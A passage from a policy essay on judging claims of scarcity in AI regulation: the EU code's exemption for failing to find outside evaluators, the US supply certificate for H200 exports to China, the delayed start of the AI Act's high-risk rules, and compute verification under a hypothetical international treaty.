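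Safety questions in a less-used language may cost little to produce. Suppose a developer has 500 safety questions in English and says that no equivalent exists in Tamil. If translating and checking each question cost $40, the set would cost $20,000. Translation would miss dangers specific to Tamil speakers, such as local slang for a drug, so the developer should also pay some of them to write new questions. The developer could fairly ask for a few months to do this, but it would have a poor case for a permanent exemption.

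Permission to use data can be harder to obtain than money. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes a Tamil model whose developers extracted text from scanned documents with tools from Bodhan AI and Sarvam AI. Both organisations' terms addressed training on the tools' output, so the developers asked for permission, but neither organisation had granted it by 26 October 2026. One public Tamil dataset also carried a licence that conflicted with the non-commercial terms of the English data it was based on. These were training data, but a careful developer could also be unable to use existing text as test data. A claimant in this position should show the assessor its request, the terms it offered and any reply.

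In restricted scientific fields, a government may hold the data and be unable to release it safely. If the developer gives the government's testers access to the model, they could run the questions themselves and return only the scores, so the developer may not need to see the data. If the testers refuse or have no time, the shortage is real, and the regulator is better placed than the developer to end it.

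## Rules that require proof of shortage

A few recent rules and proposals specify in advance what evidence is needed, whereas in most of the examples so far the assessor has had to decide. Developers who sign an EU code must let outsiders test their most advanced models unless they have searched for an evaluator and failed to appoint one. US chip makers that want to sell certain chips to China must certify that American buyers have enough. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed that the EU's rules for high-risk AI should start only once it had confirmed that standards and guidance were ready.

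| | EU code of practice | US chip export rule | Commission's proposal for high-risk AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The developer could not appoint a qualified outside evaluator | American buyers have enough chips | Companies lack the standards and guidance they need to comply |
| Evidence required | An early search that failed | Data on supply, and exports within a cap | None, because the rules wait until the Commission confirms readiness |
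| Who checks | The developer, then the EU's AI Office | The Bureau of Industry and Security | The Commission |
| Result if the claim succeeds | The developer relies on its own tests but allows for the extra uncertainty | The exporter gets a case-by-case review instead of a likely refusal | The rules start later, up to a final date |

### The EU's exemption for a failed search

Developers who sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI can meet their duties under the AI Act by following it. Its safety chapter, available online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers the most advanced models. Developers of these models have to assess at least four serious risks: that a model helps someone make biological or similar weapons, that people lose control of it, that it helps with cyberattacks, and that it manipulates people on a large scale.

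Appendix 3.5 of the code requires a developer to have independent external evaluators test the model, in addition to testing it internally. The developer is exempt if the model is at least as safe as a suitable existing one, or if the developer fails to appoint qualified evaluators despite searching early and promptly notifying those it has identified. As an example of a search, the code gives a public call that stays open for 20 business days.

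Only the exemption for a failed search requires a claim of scarcity. The duty seems to apply to each risk separately, so a developer that finds evaluators for cyberattacks but none for manipulation should be exempt only for manipulation.

Qualified evaluators need significant expertise in the risk, and technical skill and experience in testing models. They also need suitable information security, and must agree to protect any developer secrets they will see. Appendix 3.4 gives examples of expertise for evaluation teams, including a PhD or equivalent experience relevant to the risk, three years of work in a relevant field, or having designed a widely used test. Any one of these is enough, and a team can combine members who have technical skills with members who know the subject. Neither appendix lists a security clearance or a professional licence, so a developer that turned evaluators away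 for lacking one would be adding its own requirement.

Developers must also give evaluators the resources to do the work. Under Appendix 3.4, these include access to the model, including versions with the fewest safeguards where appropriate, and information about its training and earlier test results. Evaluators must also have adequate compute, staffing, engineering support and time. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most risks and methods. If an outside evaluator assures a developer that it has enough staff, the developer may rely on that assurance and would need a good reason to reject the evaluator as too small.

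A developer that uses the exemption must consider how much less it knows without outside tests when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that its model has some dangerous ability. Its own tests find nothing, but they would miss the ability 30% of the time. The probability that the model has the ability is then 3.2% (0.03/0.93). If outside evaluators also find nothing, and would miss the ability 40% of the time for unrelated reasons, the probability falls to 1.3%. A developer that accepts a probability of at most 2% could release the model after both sets of tests, but with only its own tests it would have to do more testing, add safeguards or wait.

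So a developer can have a real shortage of evaluators and still be unable to release its model. This makes the exemption less attractive to a developer that is overstating its shortage. But the developer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, and one that accepted a risk of up to 5% could release the model in either case. Unless the AI Office challenges those criteria, the developer therefore largely controls whether using the exemption would prevent a release.

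### The proposal behind the four-week search

The code's drafters had considered the shortage of evaluators before they finished the text. While they were working on the final draft, *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better* (Soder and Oueslati, 2025) proposed making outside assessment the default, with an exemption only if a four-week search found no qualified assessor. Soder and Oueslati thought this would allow for how new the field was while giving new evaluation organisations enough certainty to enter it. They also recommended accreditation, grants and public competitions to increase the supply of evaluators.

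The final code has a similar search period but is more lenient. Soder and Oueslati's proposal would require the developer to show that nobody qualified could be found, while the code only requires that it failed to appoint anyone. A developer that found five good evaluators and could not agree terms with any of them would fail the proposed test but might pass the code's. The code also gives four weeks only as an example, and Appendix 3.5 doesn't require the developer to get the AI Office's permission before going ahead without evaluators.

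Soder and Oueslati argued that the evaluation industry's youth doesn't justify doing without outside evaluators. The EU already requires yearly external scrutiny of very large online platforms, although the firms that do it were also new to the work. They pointed out that the EU also requires outside assessment of syringes and boilers. These comparisons support a general duty to use outside evaluators, but they can't show that enough people will be able to test a model for, say, biological risks by a given date.

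The number of evaluations the code requires depends on how many developers it covers. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute published with the text, the chairs of the drafting group wrote that they had assumed 5 to 15 companies. If 15 companies each release two models a year, and each model needs evaluations for four risks, they need 120 evaluations a year. Fifteen teams could do this if each completed eight a year, spending about six weeks on each. But the chairs warned that the AI Act's threshold, 10^25 operations of training compute, could cover hundreds of models within a few years. Two hundred models a year would need 800 evaluations and 100 teams. The two exemptions would reduce these numbers, as would letting one evaluation cover several similar models. A developer that predicts a shortage of evaluators under the code should say how many models it expects the code to cover.

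### How a developer could make the search fail

A developer can hold a public call for four weeks but offer so little money that anyone is unlikely to accept. Suppose an evaluation takes 100 person-days and evaluators normally charge €1,500 a day (an invented rate). A fee of €150,000 would attract bids, but €50,000 might attract none. The appendices don't set a minimum fee. The AI Office could ask what the developer offered and compare it with what the developer paid for earlier evaluations, or with the cost of the same number of days of its own testers' time.

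Poor access can have the same effect, since a careful evaluator may refuse to put its name to tests it cannot do properly. The Future of Life Institute compared how eight developers treated outside testers of their 2025 models, relying partly on the companies' own survey answers. The longest continuous access that testers had before release was more than two and up to three weeks for OpenAI's GPT-5, between three and five weeks for Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and more than five weeks for xAI's Grok 4.

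OpenAI's figure is below the four weeks (20 business days) in Appendix 3.4, but this doesn't prove that it failed to meet the code. The four weeks are a guide rather than a minimum for every test, and they include designing the tests and analysing the results, which an evaluator can partly do without the model. But if a developer offers new evaluators only two weeks and none accept, the AI Office has good reason to ask it to repeat the offer with four weeks.

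Restrictions on publishing can also deter evaluators. OpenAI required outside testers to get its approval before publishing findings from pre-release testing, to protect confidential information. Anthropic let testers publish after a review in which it could remove material. Some evaluators have accepted such terms, but others might refuse. A developer that loses a good candidate over publication terms should have to explain what confidential information it was protecting.

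Appendix 3.5 of the code requires an early search but gives no date. Suppose a call for evaluators takes four weeks, choosing one and agreeing a contract takes three, testing takes four, and writing the report takes one. The developer should then open the call at least 12 weeks before it decides whether the model is safe enough. If it opens the call six weeks before, it still meets the code's example of 20 business days, but qualified evaluators will rightly decline because two weeks remain for eight weeks of work.

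A narrow call can also exclude good candidates. A developer might ask for one organisation to cover all four risks, when several smaller ones could each cover one, or notify only evaluators that it knows are busy. The duty to notify identified evaluators promptly offers some protection, and a developer will struggle to claim that it couldn't identify any. The Future of Life Institute's comparison lists nine outside organisations that tested GPT-5. Two were government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI, which may not accept private commissions. Another was Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI. The other six, including METR and Apollo Research, are organisations a developer could contact on the first day.

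Evaluators may also be unavailable through no fault of the developer. If three developers seek evaluators in the same month, the first may hire everyone suitable. The record of a genuine search would then list qualified evaluators who wanted the work but could not start in time, and when each would be free. If the earliest date is five weeks away, the developer has a case for delaying testing by five weeks, but a much weaker case for releasing the model with no outside testing.

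The AI Office could make a failed search more informative by publishing a standard call with a minimum fee, level of access and testing period. A failed search is much stronger evidence of shortage when the assessor sets the terms, as the earlier calculation showed. But the office would have to keep the terms up to date, and an unrealistic minimum fee could deter smaller developers. The code already lets small and medium-sized companies ask the office for help finding and working with evaluators.

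Checking searches also takes staff. An office with too few technical staff could check the dates of a call but not judge whether its criteria were reasonable. The drafting chairs wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people and recommended that the EU copy the UK institute's higher pay and faster recruitment.

### Who is qualified and independent

In June 2026, about 11 months after the EU published the final code, the AI Office was still asking experts what should make an evaluator qualified. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited applications for an online workshop on evaluators' qualifications and independence, tentatively planned for 15 July. The office sought people who had tested advanced models or done serious work on how to govern such testing. It planned to use their opinions to develop requirements for evaluators.

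Until the office settles those requirements, a developer has a lot of freedom to interpret terms such as "significant domain expertise". One developer could accept an evaluator that another rejects, with both acting in good faith. More precise requirements would make false claims easier to catch, but if they were too strict they could create a real shortage, as a ban on funding from developers might.

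The office also keeps a Network of Evaluators, a list of people and organisations that agreed to join when they took part in its workshops in December 2024 or April 2025. Membership doesn't prove that an evaluator is qualified, but the office could check a failed search by asking a few members whether they had heard of the call and why they had not applied.

Developers report to the AI Office on how they have carried out the code, so the Office should be the first to learn that one has used the exemption. Public information is harder to interpret. The Future of Life Institute found no mention of outside testing for the models it examined from Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, but this isn't evidence that the companies looked for outside testers and failed to find any. Meta had also publicly refused to sign the code in 2025.

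### Certifying that there are enough chips

The US rule on chip exports requires Nvidia to certify that it has enough supply to sell to China without leaving American buyers waiting. The rule followed the failure of the GAIN AI Act, which had supporters in both parties, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). The act would have made chip makers serve American buyers first, which the new rule doesn't require.

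The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses exports, used to presume that it would refuse applications to sell China chips such as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January, BIS considers these applications case by case if the exporter meets a list of conditions. It still presumes refusal if the exporter neither provides the required certificate nor promises to submit it before export.

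The exporter must certify, with supporting data, that American customers have sufficient supply. It may not fill an order from China if this would cause "any delay" to existing or new American orders for any of its advanced chips, taking normal lead times into account. It must also certify that it won't divert foundry capacity (factory time for making chips) from similar or better chips for American users. Even an exporter with plenty of H200s cannot certify if making more of them would delay newer chips for American customers.

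"Normal lead times" could become a loophole. Suppose American buyers used to wait 20 weeks and now wait 40. An exporter could call 40 weeks normal and certify that no order was late. It could also stop accepting American orders for a while, since an order it has not accepted has no delivery date to miss. BIS could address both problems by defining the normal lead time as the average before exports began and asking for a list of the orders the exporter had refused.

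### How the export cap works

The exporter must also keep its exports to China and Macau to no more than 50% of what it has shipped to American customers for use in the United States. BIS measures both in total processing performance, a rating of a chip's peak computing speed that accounts for the precision of its calculations. The comparison covers the same product, from its first commercial shipment in the US until the exporter applies for the licence.

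Suppose a company has shipped one million chips of one model to American users, each with a rating of 16,000. Their ratings add up to 16 billion, so the company can export chips with ratings that add up to 8 billion, or 500,000 chips of the same model. If it has already exported 450,000, it can export only 50,000 more. Selling another 200,000 in the United States would raise the cap by 100,000 the next time it applied.

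*Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimated that American customers had bought a little under two million H200s and MI325Xs, so China could receive about 890,000 under the cap. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, also estimated almost 900,000 H200-equivalents. But Saif Khan, a former White House official, put the figure at about two million, according to The Korea Herald's *US approves Nvidia H200 exports to China with some conditions*. A cap of two million would require American sales of about four million. Another IAPS memo, *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* (2026), noted that future American sales would raise the cap, which might account for part of the difference.

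The cap is easier to check than a claim that supply is sufficient, but it is based on past sales, which are a poor measure of whether American buyers are currently short of chips. A company that shipped two million chips to Americans over two years could have none left and a six-month waiting list, and the cap would still allow it to export up to one million. The cap limits how much computing power China can gain, and only the supply certificate protects buyers who are waiting now.

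### Whether more H200s mean fewer newer chips

Whether a supply certificate is true may depend on where the exporter gets the chips. Selling the 700,000 H200s that Nvidia already had needed no new factory time, though it could still delay American customers who wanted H200s. Filling all the Chinese orders mentioned earlier would have required making at least 1.3 million more. In the forum post *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA’s H200 chips to China*, Lewis (2026) doubted that exporters could credibly certify this production, because the factories were already full.

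The Institute for Progress (2026), another think tank, estimated that each exported H200 would deprive American buyers of 1.7 times its own processing performance. The H200 and Nvidia's newer, much faster B200 use the same kind of fast memory, HBM3e. An H200 needs six stacks and a B200 needs eight, so the memory for 100,000 H200s could supply 75,000 B200s.

This is a worst case, because the institute assumed that memory makers could not increase production at all. If they could make enough extra memory for half of the exported H200s, the loss would be 37,500 B200s instead of 75,000. An exporter could try to show this with its memory contracts. It would need to show that suppliers had agreed to deliver extra memory because of the Chinese orders, and that American customers could not have had it instead.

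The example also shows why the certificate has to cover delays as well as factory time. Memory makers and the foundries that make processors are usually different companies. An exporter might truthfully certify that it diverted no foundry capacity, even though its H200s used up memory that B200s needed. It would still be in breach if those H200s delayed American orders for B200s.

### Checking the certificate

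The rule's independent tests check the chips' technical specifications, not supply, so they do not show how long American customers are waiting. Before each shipment leaves the United States, a laboratory with no financial stake in the sale must confirm that the chips match the technical description in the licence application. The laboratory measures processing performance, memory and connection speeds, and can test a sample instead of every chip. BIS described the tests as verifying "performance and security" in its press release, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), but the laboratories' duties in the rule concern technical specifications.

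BIS has to check the supply claim some other way. Under the rule, it will "routinely confirm the accuracy of relevant elements" of the certificates, using any methods it considers appropriate. The rule gives BIS wide powers but doesn't specify which elements are relevant, how often BIS will check or whether it will publish anything. Exporters can't tell from this how likely an audit is, so the threat of one may not deter them much.

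CNAS called the rule's safeguards "almost entirely unenforceable". That may be right about how Chinese buyers use the chips, since BIS has little power to inspect data centres in China. It is less convincing about supply, because Nvidia and AMD are American companies, and BIS could inspect their records of American orders, including promised and actual delivery dates, without entering another country.

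BIS could, for example, take a random sample of 100 American orders from the months after exports began. If exports had delayed 2% of all orders, the sample would have an 87% chance of containing at least one delayed order. Finding the cause would be harder, because a shipment can be late for many reasons. BIS would have to look at how the exporter divided its chips and memory in the week that an American order was delayed, and whether a Chinese order got the missing parts.

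The Export Control Reform Act allows civil fines of up to twice the value of a transaction. At the Korea Herald's reported price of about $27,000 per H200, a false certificate for 100,000 chips could lead to a fine of up to $5.4 billion. With a fine of that size, the audit formula would require only occasional checks. But BIS would have to prove that the certificate was false, and the meanings of "sufficient" supply and "normal" lead times are open to dispute.

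BIS may also assess certificates less strictly because the government gains from exports. President Trump allowed the sales in return for a 25% fee, which would raise $675 million on 100,000 chips at $27,000 each. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees BIS, had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster. Faster approval leaves less time to examine certificates, though it does not prove that BIS accepted false ones. A limited search of news coverage found no report of BIS checking a supply certificate, but it could have done so privately.

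### What happened to the exports

Figures published in November 2026 suggest how BIS used the rule. According to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), the House Foreign Affairs Committee disclosed that the government had approved 879,000 chips from December 2025 to May 2026. Companies had applied to export 3.4 million, so BIS approved about 26%. This suggests BIS was not approving everything, although some companies may have asked for more than they expected to get.

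The 879,000 approvals are close to the 890,000 that IAPS estimated the cap would allow. BIS might have stopped approving more because it was near the cap, or the match could be a coincidence. The cap applies to exports rather than approvals, and the approvals began before the rule took effect. Neither figure shows that American buyers had enough chips.

Far fewer chips seem to have reached mainland China. In July, Kessler told Congress there had been "minimal exports" of H200s so far, according to The Standard's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*. In August, Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000. China's government was approving each purchase and keeping most of the licensed chips outside the mainland.

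Other figures are hard to reconcile. *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (Financial Express, 2026) reports that around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. At $27,000 each, they would be worth about $16 billion. But in the quarter to 25 October, Nvidia reported only $2.4 billion in sales to China for all its licensed chips of the H200's generation, enough for about 89,000 H200s. Nvidia may not have counted many of the chips in Hong Kong as sales yet, or one of the figures may be wrong. An assessor would have to settle this before working out how much the exports had reduced American supply.

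On 17 November, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping these licensed chips to China but did not explain why. Chinese import limits are a plausible reason, but Nvidia may also have had a better use for its production elsewhere. Few chips entered China for most of the year, so the exports may have been too small or too recent to delay American buyers. The absence of well-known complaints from those buyers is therefore weak evidence that the certificates were accurate.

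The committee's disclosure is one check on these claims. *Trump admin cleared over 879k AI chip sales to Chinese firms* (Goel, 2026) reports that the Export Control Reform Act lets the committee publish confidential licensing information if it decides that secrecy would be against the national interest. BIS said it had also shared details of approved and rejected applications with Congress. If lawmakers also asked for the supply data behind a few certificates, they could test the claims without relying on BIS. Exporters that expected this would have more reason to be accurate.

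### Waiting until everyone is ready

The EU's dispute over high-risk AI was about a shortage of standards and guidance, not of chips, data or qualified staff. Most of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in products such as medical devices a year later. European standards bodies were behind schedule in writing the technical standards that would explain how to comply. A company that follows these standards can presume that it meets the requirements they cover, so companies without them face more work and more legal risk.

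In November 2025, in its Digital Omnibus package, the Commission proposed to tie the start of the rules to its own confirmation that enough support was available. The main rules would have applied six months after that confirmation, and the rules for products 12 months after it. Without confirmation, the main rules would have applied from 2 December 2027 and the rules for products from 2 August 2028. Companies would not have had to prove a shortage, because the law would have presumed that they could not reasonably comply until the Commission confirmed that there was enough support.

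This would have protected companies from a shortage they had not caused, but it would also have rewarded delay, because each month the standards were late would have given every company another month without the rules. If the Commission had been able to confirm readiness on 1 December 2026, the main rules would have started on 1 June 2027. If an argument in a standards committee had held up the last document until 1 March, the rules would have started on 1 September.

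Companies would have gained from further delay only until 2 June 2027, because after that the main rules would have started on 2 December 2027 whatever the Commission confirmed. For products, the cut-off for gaining from delay was 2 August 2027. A final start date therefore limits how much anyone can gain by being unready, and an earlier one limits it more.

Companies would have had some power to cause delay, because their employees sit on the committees that write the standards. But one company usually cannot hold up a committee alone, and companies that have already paid to comply may want the rules to start early to put pressure on competitors. The Commission would also have had a conflict of interest, because it was responsible for some of the guidance and would have had to judge whether that guidance was finished. Governments that disliked the rules might also have pressed the Commission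 to delay the confirmation.

Legislators chose fixed dates instead. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the high-risk duties will move to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, the dates the Commission had proposed as the latest possible start. A company now gains nothing directly from a late standard, because its duties begin on the same day either way. It also has a reason to want the standards early, so that it has time to use them.

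Fixed dates also have drawbacks. If the standards had been ready by 1 September 2026, the Commission's proposal would have brought in the main rules on 1 March 2027, nine months earlier than the fixed date. If the standards are still missing in December 2027, companies will have to comply without them. An honest company could spend a lot on its own methods and then have to change them when the standards arrive.

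Fixed dates remove the reward for delay only if companies believe them. The amending law came into force on 27 July 2026, less than a week before the main rules were originally due to start. Companies that had bet on a postponement could therefore put off spending that others had already done to prepare for August. If a company now thinks that late standards would create a 40% chance of another one-year postponement, it can still expect to gain almost five months on average from late standards. To make the new dates believable, the EU would have to refuse a second postponement, or at least limit it to the requirements that companies cannot meet without the missing standards.

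The EU's code for general-purpose AI avoids part of this problem because each developer has to conduct its own search for evaluators. One developer's failed search doesn't excuse the others from hiring them. Delaying a rule until everyone is ready also excuses companies that could already comply. Suppose a rule covers 1,000 companies, and 600 of them could comply before a technical standard is ready. Waiting for the standard would give up the rule's protection at all 1,000, while individual exemptions would give it up at only 400, if the regulator could tell which they were. The best argument for a common start date is that checking 1,000 applications might be too much work.

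The trade associations that opposed the Illinois audit law wanted the state to find out whether qualified auditors existed before requiring outside audits. A study would be useful, but if audits could begin only after it found enough auditors, developers could delay them by not hiring auditors, which would keep the number low. The fixed date of 1 January 2028 avoids this, but some developers may not find an auditor in time. Illinois could reduce that risk by letting a developer apply for a short extension if its records show that it searched for an auditor and offered a proper fee. The date would stay the same for everyone else.

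## Claims by states under an international limit

No treaty yet limits AI computing. If governments negotiated one, some would probably say they were short of chips, and the others would have to decide whether to believe them. A legislature can make a developer open its records, but a sovereign state has to open its records only if it has agreed to.

A state might object that a cap would leave it too few chips for the uses the treaty allows, which is a claim that its need, N, is greater than the cap. It might say it cannot spare any chips for verification (checking whether states are keeping to the treaty), which is a claim about its uncommitted supply, S − C. Or it might say it has too few chips to be dangerous, so inspectors need not come, which is a claim about its total supply, S.

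### Why a state might give two different totals

Suppose a treaty requires inspections only in states with at least 10,000 chips, and caps every state at 120% of the number it declares. A state with 12,000 chips would like to tell the inspectors that it has 9,000, to avoid inspections, and tell the officials who set the caps that it has 15,000, to raise its cap from 14,400 chips to 18,000.

The simplest defence is to have each state submit one dated declaration and use it for every purpose. A state that has 12,000 chips but declares 9,000 escapes inspection, but its cap is then 10,800, so it has to switch off or hide 1,200 chips.

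States have similar incentives outside a treaty. A low reported total helps a government that wants aid, while a high one attracts investors and suggests that other countries' export controls have failed.

Overstated holdings are easier to expose than understated ones. Inspectors can ask a state that claims 15,000 chips to show them. If a state claims 9,000, inspectors can count those and still not know whether it has others.

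### How compute accounting works

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) propose such checks in detail. Their methods were meant to catch states that break a treaty, so using them to test scarcity claims applies them to a different problem.

Both describe compute accounting, in which a state declares its large-scale computing and a verifier checks that permitted uses account for all of it. Baker and colleagues prefer tracking compute to tracking electricity, which has too many other uses, or algorithms, which take up too little space to find. They define large-scale use as thousands of advanced chips running for several months.

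| Step | What it could show about a scarcity claim | What the state has to open up | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaring chips and their uses | The total claimed, and what the state says it needs the chips for | A confidential list of clusters and jobs | Could start now, but the list is only a claim until somebody checks it |
| Locating clusters | Whether the declared chips exist and stay where they are | Data centres, to inspectors and cameras | Inspections could start now; location signals from chips need better security |
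| Matching declared work to chips | Idle or unexplained chip time | Power readings or data traffic | Needs research and perhaps millions of sensors |
| Re-running some of the work | Whether the chips did the work declared | Models, code and data, inside a secure facility | Needs secure facilities and tests that are harder to fool |
| Searching for undeclared sites | Supply the state left out | Chip purchase records, staff and suspect buildings | Whistleblower programmes and interviews need little preparation; tracing existing chips is hard |

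Declaring who owns the chips is less sensitive than listing the jobs they run, since a list of jobs would contain a laboratory's most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. For the lists of jobs, they suggest technology that lets a verifier run agreed tests on a model without seeing it.

Inspectors could locate the chips by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. A less intrusive method is to verify each chip's approximate location from how quickly it responds to servers around the world. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location. Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that it had deployed technology to track its chips, according to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit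 China's AI industry hard*. A government with a good laboratory may be able to defeat such technology even if it deters smugglers.

The verifier then compares the work declared with the time available. Suppose a state declares 100,000 H100 chips, which provide 72 million chip-hours in 30 days. Its declared jobs account for 68 million, leaving 4 million unexplained. At 40% of peak speed, an H100 performs about 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour, so the unexplained hours allow about 5.8 × 10^24 operations. That is too little for a training run of 10^25 operations, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, but two months with the same gap would be enough.

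The 4 million chip-hours are equivalent to about 5,600 chips running all month. If those chips were idle, the state had chips to spare for verification.

A state that wants to appear short of chips could keep them busy by running its jobs inefficiently. For example, a job that a good engineer could finish in 10 million chip-hours might take 15 million. Baker and colleagues propose sensors that measure how much power the chips draw, and they list unnecessarily slow jobs as one sign of hidden work. The same sign would reveal this kind of waste, but the verifier would need to know how fast a well-run job should be. Baker and colleagues consider estimating this an unsolved research problem.

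Scher and Thiergart describe a way to avoid examining some jobs. A data centre could divide its chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The chips could still answer users' questions but couldn't efficiently join a large training run. This needs physical access but no access to code, so it suits a state whose real objection to verification is that it could expose secrets.

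When a job needs examining, the verifier reruns randomly chosen segments of it on trusted chips and checks whether the results roughly match. This can show that a declared job took place, but not that the state needed to run it. A state might also fake records well enough to pass, so Baker and colleagues want further tests to prevent that.

The search for undeclared sites matters most when a state says it has few chips. Baker and colleagues suggest tracking random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction. A commercial case shows how records of chips can help. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites reporting that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors since 2023, while Nvidia found the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The gap of about 50,000 doesn't prove smuggling, but an inspector could ask the company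 to explain it.

Staff are another source of information. The developers' papers list 287 contributors to GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, so a secret project of that size would involve many people who might talk. But a government could limit the secret to a small, closely watched group, and such projects will need fewer people as AI does more of the work.

A state that wants to cheat will do so where verification is weakest. If the verifier would catch 90% of false job records but only 20% of hidden data centres, the state will hide a data centre and have about a 20% chance of being caught. Scher and Thiergart add that if a treaty banned large training runs, a violator might split one across many sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each. Inspectors might therefore have to visit sites that look too small to matter.

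Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that most of the methods they reviewed needed years of research, but that more physical access could often replace the missing technology. A state that refuses inspections because better technology is coming is therefore asking for a delay, and should say how long it would last.

### Whether verification is affordable

Nobody has built a complete system of this kind, so nobody has measured how much compute it would use. A rough estimate is possible for re-running, the step that needs the most compute.

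If a state has falsified 2% of its declared segments, a random sample of 150 has a 95% chance of including at least one false segment, however many segments there are in total. If each segment takes 1,000 chip-hours to re-run, a monthly sample of 150 uses 1.8 million chip-hours a year, or $5.4 million at the earlier rate of $3 per chip-hour. A state with a million chips has 8.8 billion chip-hours a year, so the re-runs would use about 0.02% of them. Even if the re-runs took 50 times as much compute, they would use only about 1%.

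A state with 5,000 chips has about 44 million chip-hours a year, and the same sample would take 4% of them. Its claim that compute is too scarce is therefore stronger than the large state's, much as a small developer has a stronger claim about the fixed costs of monitoring. But its jobs would probably be smaller, so repeating a segment of one should use less compute.

In Baker and colleagues' design, the verifier provides, secures and operates the chips for these tests, while the inspected state controls what information leaves the building. Under this arrangement, the state could not justify refusing a re-run by saying it has no chips to spare. It might still object to the risk of theft, which is a serious concern but separate from scarcity.

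Verification would be very expensive if it required replacing existing chips, which may have security flaws that nobody can repair. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, which a state could reasonably call unaffordable. Sensors separate from the chips would cost far less. At an illustrative price of $500 each, sensors for a million chips would cost $500 million, or 1.7% of the cost of the chips. Using one sensor for every rack of 72 chips would reduce the total to about $7 million, but the readings would be less precise. A state that claims verification is unaffordable should therefore specify the method and the margin of error.

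### How much compute China has

China is the best test case for these ideas because its developers complain of shortages, its government advertises abundance, and several groups have made independent estimates. China has not made any of the statements below in negotiations over a compute limit.

In January 2026, Tang Jie, founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu (Z.ai), said hardware was a central obstacle to catching up with American companies, according to Exame's *Produção de chips trava ambição da China em IA* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal. Justin Lin, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, estimated at most a 20% chance that a Chinese company would overtake OpenAI and Anthropic within three to five years.

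The complaints grew in November, when new US rules required data centres outside the United States to get a licence before renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese customers. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that reduced access "sets everyone back in China", according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said his company's shortage of computing power could get worse over the next two years. The Hindustan Times, which reported Wu's comment, also said observers believe Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance have large stockpiles of advanced Nvidia chips.

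These statements could be sincere and still be weak evidence of a shortage under a treaty. Tencent is comparing what it has with what it would need to keep up with American companies. That could be more than China is likely to have, even if it had plenty of chips for the uses a treaty allowed. Executives may also find a shortage a convenient explanation for slow progress. In the summer, when Elon Musk predicted that a Chinese company would match Anthropic's Fable model in early 2027, Tang replied that it "won't take that long". Both of Tang's statements could be right if Chinese developers need less compute than American ones to reach the same result.

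Chinese officials have published a series of rapidly rising totals for the country's "intelligent" (AI) computing, measured in EFLOPS (10^18 operations per second).

| Date | Official AI computing capacity, in EFLOPS |
|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 90 |
| August 2025 (announced) | 780 |
| End of 2025 | 1,590 |
| End of March 2026 | 1,880 |
| End of June 2026 | 2,185 |

The first figure comes from the industry ministry, via the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025). The second comes from the National Data Administration, via Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity ranks second globally* (2025). Capacity is unlikely to have grown almost ninefold in about eight months. Chips perform low-precision arithmetic several times faster than high-precision arithmetic, so a change in the precision counted could explain much of the jump, although this explanation appears in neither publication. Under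 a treaty, a state could choose whichever counting method suited it and still report a truthful total. A declaration needs to list how many chips of each model the state has, so that the verifier can convert them to computing capacity.

CGTN (2026) specified that the March figure was for 16-bit arithmetic. An H100 performs about 10^15 such operations per second, so about 1,000 H100s provide one EFLOPS. If the other recent totals use the same precision, China had the equivalent of about 1.6 million H100s at the end of 2025 and 2.2 million in June 2026.

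Outsiders can estimate a state's compute surprisingly well. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up the chips that Chinese companies obtain by every route and estimated a total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. A colleague's estimate, worked backwards from the compute that Chinese models would need, was nearly the same.

| Source of compute | H100-equivalents | Range | Main uncertainty |
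|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | How many A100 chips went to China before the 2022 export controls |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.35 million | How much smuggling nobody has detected |
| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | Sales, and how Huawei's chips compare with an H100 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million | The size of data centres abroad, mostly in South-East Asia, and who uses them |

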